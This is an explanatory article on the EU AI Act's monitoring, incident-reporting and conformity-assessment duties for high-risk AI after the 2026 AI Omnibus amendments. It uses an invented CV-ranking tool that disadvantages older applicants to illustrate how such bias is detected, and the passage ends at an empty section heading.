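# Keeping high-risk AI systems safe after release under the EU AI Act: incident reporting, warnings and updates

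## Which AI systems are high-risk, and from when do duties after release apply?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Chatbots and some other systems carry transparency duties, and the rest carry none. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, was preparing the law, it expected about 85% of AI systems to fall into this last group, an estimate that still appears in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

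Before releasing a high-risk system, the company behind it must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. After release, the company must monitor how the system performs, report serious incidents to the authorities and correct what goes wrong. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems and left some doubt about when the duties after release begin.

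### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6(1) sets out one way an AI system can be high-risk, based on product safety law. The system qualifies if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if that kind of product needs third-party assessment. The Commission's examples include AI in robot-assisted surgery.

The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that merely assists users, saves time or improves performance does not have a safety function. In a lift, a system that detects a person between the doors would count as a safety component, while one that sends cars to busy floors to shorten the wait normally would not. The definition still covers components whose failure puts people in danger,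 so the second system would count if its failure did that.

Duties after release depend on which section of Annex I covers the product. The AI Act applies directly to products in Section A, which include medical devices, lifts and toys. Article 2(2) exempts products in Section B, such as aircraft, from nearly all of the Act, including the articles on monitoring and incident reports. Lawmakers are supposed to write matching requirements into each sector's rules.

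The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Article 72 on monitoring and Article 73 on incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. If an AI system then fails to stop a factory robot when a worker steps too close, the manufacturer will report the failure under machinery law, on terms the Commission has yet to settle.

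For Section A products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act apply in those cases. This power covers Article 20, on corrective action, but not Articles 72 and 73.

The other route depends on what the system is for. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

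- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- access to essential services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The European Commission explains that a system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it matches one of the specific uses listed for that area. Recruitment is one of those uses, and the Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

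Under Article 6(3), some Annex III systems are not classed as high-risk if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasons before release, and authorities can ask to see them. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes in *High risk AI systems* that the exception never applies to a system that profiles individuals. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including performance at work. A tool that scores job applicants on their CVs fits this definition, so its provider will struggle to argue that it is not high-risk.

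### Who does what

Article 3 defines the provider and the deployer, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, gives the current wording. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges money. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as an employer, a hospital or a public agency. An employer that builds a recruitment tool for its own use is both the provider and the deployer.

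The supply chain may also include importers and distributors. An importer is a person or company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of a non-EU company. A distributor is anyone other than the provider or importer who makes the system available, such as a reseller. Either may know which customers have a system when the provider does not.

The market surveillance authority is the national regulator that checks products in use and can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall them. The AI Office, part of the Commission, takes over that role for some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

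Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but several had still not done so a year later, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a definitive single point of contact. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had sent names that awaited final national decisions.

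### An example: a tool that ranks CVs

An invented case helps show how the rules work. A provider sells a tool that ranks CVs and proposes a shortlist. Three hundred employers in several member states use it. The tool runs on the provider's servers for 200 of them and on the employers' own servers for the other 100. Each employer receives five applications a day from people over 50 and at least as many from younger people.

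At first the tool shortlists 20% of younger applicants and 20% of applicants over 50. After the provider ships an update, the rate stays at 20% for younger applicants but falls to 16% for those over 50. All these figures are made up.

The fall is hard for any single employer to notice. One that used to shortlist five applicants over 50 in five days now shortlists four, which could also happen in a slow week. Across all 300 employers, the tool handles 1,500 applications a day from people over 50, and the number it shortlists drops from 300 to 240. That means 60 people a day miss a place they would have had before the update. They have no obvious way to find out, because it is often impossible to establish why an AI system reached a decision. The European Commission notes that this makes it hard to judge whether a system treated someone unfairly in hiring.

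### Why a system that passed its checks can become unsafe

In the example, an update caused the problem. The provider may have retrained the tool to match CVs more closely to job advertisements and found that the average quality of the shortlists improved, which can happen even when results for one group get worse.

A system can also go wrong without being modified, because its users, their data or the software around it change. A tool tested on applications for office jobs may receive nurses' CVs for the first time when a hospital signs up, or CVs from a country where people lay out their careers differently. If an employer replaces the program that turns uploaded documents into text, the new one might drop the dates of older jobs, and the ranking tool would then treat long careers as short ones.

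Some defects are present before release but are too rare for testing to catch. Suppose a fault affects one CV in 10,000. A test on 1,000 CVs has about a 90% chance of missing it. The 300 employers together process at least 3,000 applications a day, so the fault would turn up about every three days. No provider can test on this scale before release, but use only helps to find such faults if somebody collects the results.

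The Act takes this partly into account. Its definition of an AI system covers those that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission says in its FAQ that a system's evolution has no legal consequences in principle, but that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate such changes in their risk management. A large enough change can require a new conformity assessment.

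### What the AI Omnibus postponed

The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, kept that date but postponed the application of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Section 1 contains Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Section 2 contains the technical requirements, and Section 3 sets out the duties of providers, deployers and others. The legislators postponed these sections mainly because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

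Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, outside the postponed block. Comparing the dates before and after the amendment gives an odd result.

| Rules | Systems | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 | Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 | Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
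| Articles 72 and 73 | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

On paper, the Omnibus, which was meant to give companies more time, made the monitoring and incident-reporting duties for regulated products start a year sooner. The original Act delayed Article 6(1) together with "the corresponding obligations", according to *The AI Act*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide to the law. That phrase was broad enough to cover these duties, which are in Articles 72 and 73. The Omnibus replaced it with a reference to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, and nothing in the new text delays Articles 72 and 73.

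### Do the monitoring and reporting duties already apply?

Read literally, the amended Act makes both articles applicable now. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert database of digital regulation, lists the duties for systems under Annex I, Section A as in force since 2 August 2026 and describes the Omnibus as "bringing forward" the requirement. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also stresses that the deferral is limited to Chapter III, although the continuing duties it refers to are mainly those on transparency.

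The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 fall on providers of high-risk AI systems. Only Article 6 determines which systems those are; the definitions in Article 3 do not include "high-risk AI system". Until Article 6 applies, it is hard to identify anyone who has to monitor or report.

The Commission made this argument itself while the Omnibus was still a proposal, in a presentation to a working group of member states on 15 December 2025. The Council of the EU circulated the presentation as *Omnibus VII* (2025). The Commission argued that no AI system is high-risk as long as Section 1 of Chapter III does not apply. Duties outside the postponed sections "may already apply", it said, but they "do not yet have practical effect" because nobody is subject to them.

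The Commission's slide is the closest thing to an official answer, but it does not mention Articles 72 or 73. Its example was Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. A slide deck also does not bind a court. The legislators later changed the proposal, replacing the Commission's link between the start date and the availability of standards with fixed dates. But the proposal postponed the same three sections as the final law, so the reasoning still applies.

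Official pages published since then fit the Commission's argument. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the rules on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy as enforceable from 2 August 2026, and high-risk systems only under the later dates. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, goes further and dates the reporting duty itself to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Those dates are probably right in practice, but the text of the Act does not date the reporting duty that way.

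Two other provisions in the Omnibus also suggest that Articles 72 and 73 do not apply before the high-risk rules do. First, its new rules for machinery must reflect both articles and must apply by 2 August 2028. According to recital 42, EU legislators chose that date to avoid a legal gap and to match the start of the AI Act's own high-risk rules. That choice would make little sense if the two articles had already applied for two years. Second, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan that providers need under Article 72. This deadline is three months before the Annex III date, but thirteen months after the duty would have begun on a literal reading.

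Under a literal reading, the duties after release would also apply before two duties that support them. The provider's duty to correct a faulty system (Article 20) and the deployer's duty to monitor the system and inform the provider (Article 26) are both in the postponed Section 3. A provider would have to report a serious incident, but the AI Act would not yet require it to fix the cause or require deployers to tell it about the incident.

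The Commission's view is therefore stronger. In practice, monitoring and incident reporting start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, Section A. Some doubt remains until a court or the Commission specifically addresses Articles 72 and 73, so a cautious manufacturer of AI medical devices might prefer to have a reporting procedure ready. Other laws still apply in the meantime. For example, an employer whose recruitment tool disadvantages older applicants can already breach age discrimination rules.

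### Systems already on the market

The exemption for existing systems matters more in practice than the dispute over dates. Under Article 111(2) as amended, a high-risk system released before the high-risk rules take effect is exempt from the Act unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The article refers to a single date of application, although there are now two. On the natural reading, the date for a system's own category applies, so the cut-off for a recruitment tool is 2 December 2027.

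The exemption covers the whole Act except the prohibited practices, so it makes little practical difference whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply. A recruitment tool on sale today was released before December 2027, so Article 111(2) exempts its provider from both articles even if they already apply.

Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model once a provider has lawfully released one unit, provided the design stays the same. The exemption therefore depends on the release date of the first unit. This is generous, because EU product law usually applies to each unit individually. The extension also rests on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and Article 111(2) itself does not contain the words "type and model".

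If the first employer starts using the CV-ranking tool in November 2027, the provider can sign up the other 299 in 2028 and 2029, and the whole group stays outside the Act. If the first employer starts in January 2028, the Act covers all 300, even if the tool, the employers and the applicants are the same.

Two things can end the exemption. The first is a significant change to the system's design, after which the provider must meet all the high-risk rules, including conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 177* page, which reproduces a recital of the original Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", the Act's term for an unplanned change after release that affects a system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that wants to keep its exemption therefore has a reason to avoid large changes, possibly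 including large repairs.

The other is a deadline for the public sector. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. If the provider had designed the CV tool for ministries and city councils, the tool's exemption would end then. A tool meant only for private employers could stay outside the Act for as long as its design does not change. AI components of certain large EU databases, listed in Annex X, follow a separate timetable that ends on 31 December 2030.

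Some official pages still show the rule from before the Omnibus. The Commission's FAQ, for instance, gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems. A provider that relied on it could wrongly conclude that a tool released in early 2027 is covered from the start.

The EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion in January 2026, before the delay became law. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* (2026), they accepted that there could be good reasons to change the timetable but warned against long periods in which high-risk systems reach the market before the core requirements apply. The exemption makes that concern more serious, because many of the systems released during the delay will remain exempt after it ends.

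The duties after release apply in full to the CV-ranking tool only if its provider released it after 2 December 2027. In the rest of this example, the provider is assumed to have done so.

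## How does conformity assessment work, and what can it miss?

In the conformity assessment, the provider of the CV-ranking tool has to show that it runs a quality management system and that the tool meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool. For recruitment tools, the provider does all of this itself, and nobody outside the company has to look at the tool before the first employer uses it.

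### What the provider has to show

Articles 9 to 15 are written in general terms. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn them into questions that the maker of a recruitment tool can answer. For the CV-ranking tool, the articles come to roughly this:

| Article | Requirement | What the provider might do |
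|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | List foreseeable harms, such as fewer places for older applicants, and test for them |
| 10 | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, examined for bias | Check that the training data include enough CVs from people over 50 and do not simply repeat past discrimination |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the design, the data, the tests and their results |
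| 12 | Automatic logs | Record each ranking and the version of the tool that produced it |
| 13 | Instructions for deployers | State how accurate the tool is and where it performs badly |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let recruiters question and override a ranking |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Check that unusual layouts, or hidden text meant to raise a score, do not distort the ranking |

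The quality management system required by Article 17 concerns the company more than the product. The provider must document who is responsible for what, how it tests its systems and how it controls changes to them. Before release, it must also set up procedures for monitoring systems in use and reporting serious incidents, and include the monitoring plan in the technical documentation.

The Omnibus reduced this paperwork for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. SMEs may also simplify parts of the quality management system, unless they have partner or linked companies.

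Once the provider is satisfied that the system complies, it signs the EU declaration of conformity (Article 47) and so takes legal responsibility for that compliance. It must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years. It also adds the CE marking (Article 48), which is used on toys and phone chargers too and can be digital for software. It then registers the system in an EU database (Article 49). Anyone can read a recruitment tool's instructions for use there, but the provider keeps the test reports. Providers register policing and migration systems in a closed part of the database, and critical infrastructure systems in national registers.

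### Who carries out the assessment

Recruitment tools, like all other Annex III systems outside biometrics, follow the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out a short procedure with three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements. It then verifies that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

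The Annex VII procedure requires a notified body, an independent organisation designated to carry out conformity assessments. The notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can ask for the training and test data, demand further tests or run its own, and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then carries out periodic audits. Certificates for Annex III systems last up to four years.

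Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need this procedure. These include systems for remote identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and for emotion recognition. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements, or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute. *Article 43 conformity assessment* requires a provider to use a notified body if it does not apply the available specifications, applies a standard only in part, or has no standard to apply. If a police, immigration or asylum authority will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

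AI in products under Annex I, Section A follows the procedure in the relevant product law. For example, if software reads medical scans, the notified body that assesses it as a medical device also checks the AI requirements. The European Union changed the rule for these products, Article 43(3), in the Omnibus, and the assessment must now also cover the quality management system, with audits afterwards. The European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the old wording, with a notice that the text is out of date.

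The amended article lets notified bodies that already work under product law assess the AI requirements, provided that an authority has checked their independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 describes their interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it six months before the AI requirements for these products start in August 2028. But the article sets a deadline for applying and no end date for the power, so a body that applied in time has a good argument for continuing while its application is pending. Manufacturers would still be wise to ask their notified body where its application stands.

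Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by relying on harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

The other change concerns systems that the AI Office supervises. Under the new Article 75(1e), the Commission is responsible for assessing these systems before release if they need a third-party assessment. A notified body does the work on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays that body directly. This will mostly affect biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a company built a CV-ranking tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the tool after release, but the company would still assess it itself before release.

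### Which standards are ready

Article 15 requires "appropriate accuracy" but says little about what providers should measure. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft them at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each published standard against the Act and, if the standard passes, has its reference published in the Official Journal. From then on, providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply.

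One standard, for quality management systems, became a harmonised standard in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still drafts in the summer. The table shows their status on 10 July 2026, as reported in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

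| Subject | Draft | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August |
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | Public consultation until 16 July |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation finished, new vote to come |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Consultation expected in September |
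| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Consultation expected in September |

CEN-CENELEC exaggerated when it wrote that the new standard "changes everything". The standard supports Article 17, so it helps a provider with the first check in Annex VI, but it does not cover how to test a CV-ranking tool for bias. It also does little for biometric providers, who cannot choose internal control until there are standards or common specifications for the requirements themselves. If neither is ready in time, every provider releasing a new biometric system after 2 December 2027 will need a notified body.

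The drafts are well behind schedule. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the cybersecurity draft went out for consultation in May 2026 instead of August 2025, and lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the final vote if the consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then wait for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The quality management standard did go through a final vote. If the bias standard skips it, a weakness that someone points out during the consultation could remain in the first edition, which providers would use when the high-risk rules start.

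### What the tests would show about the CV-ranking tool

Suppose the provider tests the tool before release on 1,000 CVs, half of them from people over 50. The tool shortlists 100 people from each half, or 20%. The provider records the result, completes its checks and signs the declaration.

Nothing is wrong with this assessment. The fall to 16% comes with a later update, so no test of the first version could have found it. The rules on substantial modification determine whether the provider must repeat the assessment for the update.

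Now suppose the fault had been there from the start. The tool would then be expected to shortlist 100 younger applicants and 80 older ones in the test. A gap that size arises by chance fairly often, so a standard statistical test at the 5% significance level would detect the fault less than 40% of the time. The provider would need about 1,450 CVs from each age group for an 80% chance of finding it. With 500 CVs from each group, the provider would almost certainly have found a larger fault, such as the tool shortlisting only 10% of older applicants.

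Careful providers can do better by changing only the dates that reveal the applicant's age in a CV and checking whether its ranking changes. This removes most of the chance variation, because the two versions are otherwise identical. The test can still miss faults that depend on how real careers differ, such as low scores for job titles that nobody has used since the 1990s.

### Test conditions and real use

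A provider tests with the data it has, so its test set will probably resemble the job applications its first customers receive, rather than those of a hospital that starts using the tool later. The test may also check only how the tool ranks candidates. Punzi and colleagues divide AI-assisted recruitment into five stages, from extracting the text of a CV to the recruiter's final decision, and a fault can arise at any of them. A tool that ranks fairly in a test can produce unfair results when busy recruiters read only the top of the list.

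The Act lets providers look beyond the laboratory before release. Article 10 requires data suited to the setting in which the system will be used, and Article 60 allows tests under real conditions. The Omnibus extended that testing option from Annex III systems to products under Annex I, Section A. Such a trial could be quick, since twenty employers would together receive 100 applications a day from people over 50, enough to reach 1,450 in 15 working days.

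The reply is good for faults that exist at release and affect the employers in the trial. But applicants must normally consent to take part, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. A trial also cannot include either an employer that signs up two years later or document software that nobody has installed yet.

### Providers that judge their own work

Under internal control, the company that decides whether the tool is ready also earns money from releasing it. Even honest testers may choose an easier test set or explain away a poor result, especially as a launch date approaches. A provider may also lack information about its own product. Punzi and colleagues point out that a company that builds on another firm's general-purpose model may not get the technical details it needs to demonstrate compliance, although it remains responsible for the finished system.

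The EU's legislators accepted this for a practical reason. Recital 125 of the original Act limits third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers came from product safety and these AI systems pose different kinds of risk. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to other Annex III uses, taking into account whether notified bodies have the capacity. So far the legislators have not prepared for such an extension. The new list of codes that defines what each notified body may assess covers product laws and biometric systems, but not recruitment.

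Self-assessment also has consequences for the provider. By signing the declaration, the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance. Authorities can demand the documentation behind the declaration, and a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. How much this deters providers depends on whether authorities ask for the documentation, and several member states have been slow to designate their authorities.

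A notified body could help by rejecting a test set that contained hardly any older applicants, or by noticing that 500 CVs per group were too few. But it would be a company paid by the provider it assesses, and it could not have found the fault in the example, because that fault was not in the first version.

### No fixed limit on error or bias

The Act does not say how large a difference between age groups is acceptable. Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", and accuracy under Article 15 must be "appropriate". The provider decides what these words mean for its tool, unless an authority or a court disagrees.

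That choice can determine whether a tool passes. In 1978, US regulators adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that treats a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. They wrote it for race, sex and ethnicity, but a provider could apply it to age. The updated CV-ranking tool would then pass, because its 16% is exactly four-fifths of 20%, but 60 people a day would still lose their place. The same tool would fail if the limit were nine-tenths.

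There are good reasons not to set a single number in law. A difference that is tolerable in an initial screening of CVs may be unacceptable in a system that detects tumours, and providers could treat any official limit as permission to go right up to it. EU discrimination law does not set a percentage either. Because the provider has to choose and document its threshold before testing, an authority can later challenge the choice, and the provider cannot relax the threshold unnoticed after seeing the results.

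This answers the argument for a universal number, but it lets each provider set its own limit for the same kind of tool. Two companies selling CV-ranking software could choose limits of four-fifths and nine-tenths, and both could declare compliance. The standards on bias and risk management could narrow that range, which is one reason their delay matters.

It also matters who writes the standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed a complaint from a non-governmental organisation that private bodies were drafting far-reaching standards without enough openness or accountability. The Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, but asked it to ensure the process becomes more transparent. A standard could determine how much bias is tolerable in a recruitment tool, and few job applicants will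 ever see it.

### What the assessment leaves behind

The best argument for assessment before release may be the record it creates. If an employer noticed that the tool was shortlisting 16% of applicants over 50, it could conclude little from that figure alone, since those applicants might have suited the jobs less well. A provider that kept its test set can run the updated tool on the same CVs and compare the results with the 20% it recorded before release, without waiting for new applicants or arguing about whether they were typical. The logs show which version produced each ranking, and the technical documentation shows what data went into that version.

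This is harder for some groups than for others. EU law gives the strictest protection to "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity and health, but age is not one of them. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets providers use special-category data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A provider that tested for ethnic bias before release may therefore have to collect new data to check an update.

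The record also depends on what the provider chose to measure. Article 13 requires the instructions to give performance figures for particular groups only "when appropriate", and Article 12 does not require a recruitment tool's logs to include applicants' ages. A provider that had measured only the average quality of its shortlists would conclude that the update was an improvement.

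## How can a provider find out that a released system is failing?

The provider cannot notice that the updated CV-ranking tool shortlists only 16% of applicants over 50 unless the employers that use it supply results by age. Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to look for such problems, but it does not list what to measure, and employers hold much of the data.

### What the provider must collect

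The article requires a "post-market monitoring system". Article 3(25) defines this as all the activities through which a provider collects and reviews experience from the use of its systems, so that it can identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Paragraph 2 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant performance data for as long as the system is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*). The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the requirements it had to meet before release.

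Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For a recruitment tool, these could include the chatbots that applicants use to write their CVs. If older applicants use chatbots less and the tool favours chatbot-style wording, a gap could open between older and younger applicants' results without any update to the tool.

Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The Act sets no minimum frequency for checks and does not require providers to break down results by age. A provider that chose the four-fifths rule as its limit before release could also find the gap between age groups and accept it.

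### The monitoring plan

Before release, the provider must prepare a monitoring plan that sets out how it will find failures. Punzi and colleagues suggest that the plan for a recruitment tool should cover how the provider detects changes in the data, declining performance and new risks to fundamental rights. They suggest it should also cover how the results reach the people who manage risk, what triggers a correction, and how the provider uses feedback from deployers and users.

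The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for post-market monitoring plans, with a list of elements every plan must include, by 2 February 2026. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), written while that rule still stood, said that little was known about the plan beyond its scope and some general recommendations.

The Omnibus replaced the binding template with guidance, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. The guidance must include a template, and recital 41 describes it as voluntary. The European Union justified the change by saying it would let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation.

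A tumour detector and a CV-ranking tool do need different checks. But a binding template could have required every provider to state which groups it compares, how often, and how large a difference prompts an investigation, without setting the figures itself. Without such a template, two makers of recruitment software can submit plans that an authority cannot easily compare. The guidance may also come too late to influence how a provider releasing its tool in December 2027 designs the logs.

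### Who keeps the logs

High-risk systems must record events automatically. Article 12, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring and let deployers monitor the system. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of each use and the people who verified the result. So the provider of a recruitment tool, for example, decides which events are relevant.

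Providers must keep the logs they control under Article 19, and deployers must do the same under Article 26(6). In the example, the provider holds the logs for the 200 employers on its servers, while the other 100 employers hold their own. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

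A small employer that deletes its logs after six months, the minimum period, may do so before it has enough data to reveal a problem. An employer with five applicants a day who are over 50 will have about 900 of them in that time. With 900 people in each age group, a standard test has only about a 60% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 16% and 20%.

### What employers and applicants can notice

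Article 26(5) gives deployers their own duty to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to inform the provider. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must also suspend its use and alert the authority.

The provider largely decides what employers look for, because it writes the instructions. Recruiters who are told to "watch for unusual results" will not notice a gap of four percentage points, but weekly counts of applicants and shortlisted candidates by age group might reveal it once somebody adds them up. A bank that uses the tool may monitor it differently, because it fulfils its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

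Applicants can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, and the provider can ask employers to pass on complaints they receive. Complaints work well for exposing faults that one person can see, such as a rejection letter that lists the wrong qualifications, but poorly for exposing a small change in rates. Each employer wrongly turns away only about one older applicant every five days. That person sees only their own rejection, and employers were already turning away four in five applicants before the update.

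### Methods for detecting a failure

The simplest method is to compare current results with a baseline. If a provider knows from long experience that its recruitment tool shortlists 20% of applicants over 50, it needs data on about 750 new applicants from that group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 16%. But the rate can also fall because employers are advertising different jobs. Comparing older and younger applicants over the same period accounts for changes that affect both groups equally, though it requires more data.

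A provider can also watch the inputs. Suppose an employer installs new document software, and the share of CVs with no date for the first job rises from 5% to 15%. One common measure, the population stability index, takes each category's new share minus its old share, multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and adds up the results:

(0.15 − 0.05) × ln(0.15 / 0.05) + (0.85 − 0.95) × ln(0.85 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12

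By a widely used rule of thumb, values above 0.1 are worth investigating. This check doesn't require the applicants' ages or the outcomes of their applications, and a change this large shows up in 50 or 60 CVs, which is less than a week's worth for one employer. But it would miss the fault in the main example, where the applicants' CVs stayed the same and the tool changed.

Comparing error rates across groups is a more direct check than comparing shortlisting rates, because a difference in shortlisting rates does not prove that the tool made mistakes. An error here means leaving a suitable applicant off the shortlist. Employers seldom find out about such errors because they do not interview the people they reject, and the later performance of those they hire reveals little about the rest.

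As a partial remedy, recruiters can read a random sample of the rejected CVs, without seeing the tool's ranking, and mark the ones they would have shortlisted. In the example, the tool rejects 1,260 applicants over 50 each day, and about 5% of them would have had a place before the update. An audit of 100 of these applicants' CVs would find about five such people, and two recruiters could easily disagree about that many. Audits of this size are more useful for explaining a known gap than for discovering one.

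After an update, the provider can run the old version in the background for a few days on the same CVs and count how many applicants in each age group gained or lost a place. This avoids most of the noise from comparing different applicants.

### How much data it takes

The usual formula for comparing two rates shows how many people the provider needs in each age group. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap, it is:

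n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) / (0.20 − 0.16)²

This comes to just over 1,440 people, and a slightly different version of the formula gives nearly 1,450, the figure used for testing before release. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people. How long it takes to reach the required number depends on whose data the provider can combine.

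| Source of data | Applicants over 50 per day | Time to reach 1,450 |
|---|---|---|
| One employer | 5 | 290 days |
| Ten employers | 50 | 29 days |
| The 100 employers on their own servers | 500 | About 3 days |
| The 200 employers on the provider's servers | 1,000 | About a day and a half |
| All 300 employers | 1,500 | About a day |

A single employer would need most of a year to see the gap, and in that time the tool would cause about 17,400 older applicants across all 300 employers to lose their place. With pooled data, the provider could see the gap after about a day.

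The provider should not run this test every day at the 5% level, because even a tool that works perfectly would trigger a false alarm about once every 20 days. Tightening the level to 0.1% raises the number needed to about 3,140 per group, which the 300 employers together supply in just over two days. If the provider tests each batch of that size once, it can expect a false alarm less than once in five years. A single employer would need about 630 days to supply one batch.

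Pooling data from different employers can also show a gap between age groups that doesn't exist at any single employer. Suppose one employer shortlists 10% of applicants in each age group and receives 80 older and 20 younger applicants, while another shortlists 30% of each group and receives 20 older and 80 younger ones. Together, they shortlist 14% of older applicants and 26% of younger ones. The provider therefore has to compare the age groups within each employer first and then combine the differences.

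Faults that affect only some customers can be hard to see in data pooled from all of them. If the tool fails only at ten hospitals, a four-point gap there shrinks to about 0.13 points across all 300 employers, too small to notice. The ten hospitals' own data would reveal the gap in about a month, but only if the provider examines them as a group. Each extra grouping adds another chance of a false alarm, which is a good reason for the plan to name the important groupings in advance.

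### Whether the provider may have the data

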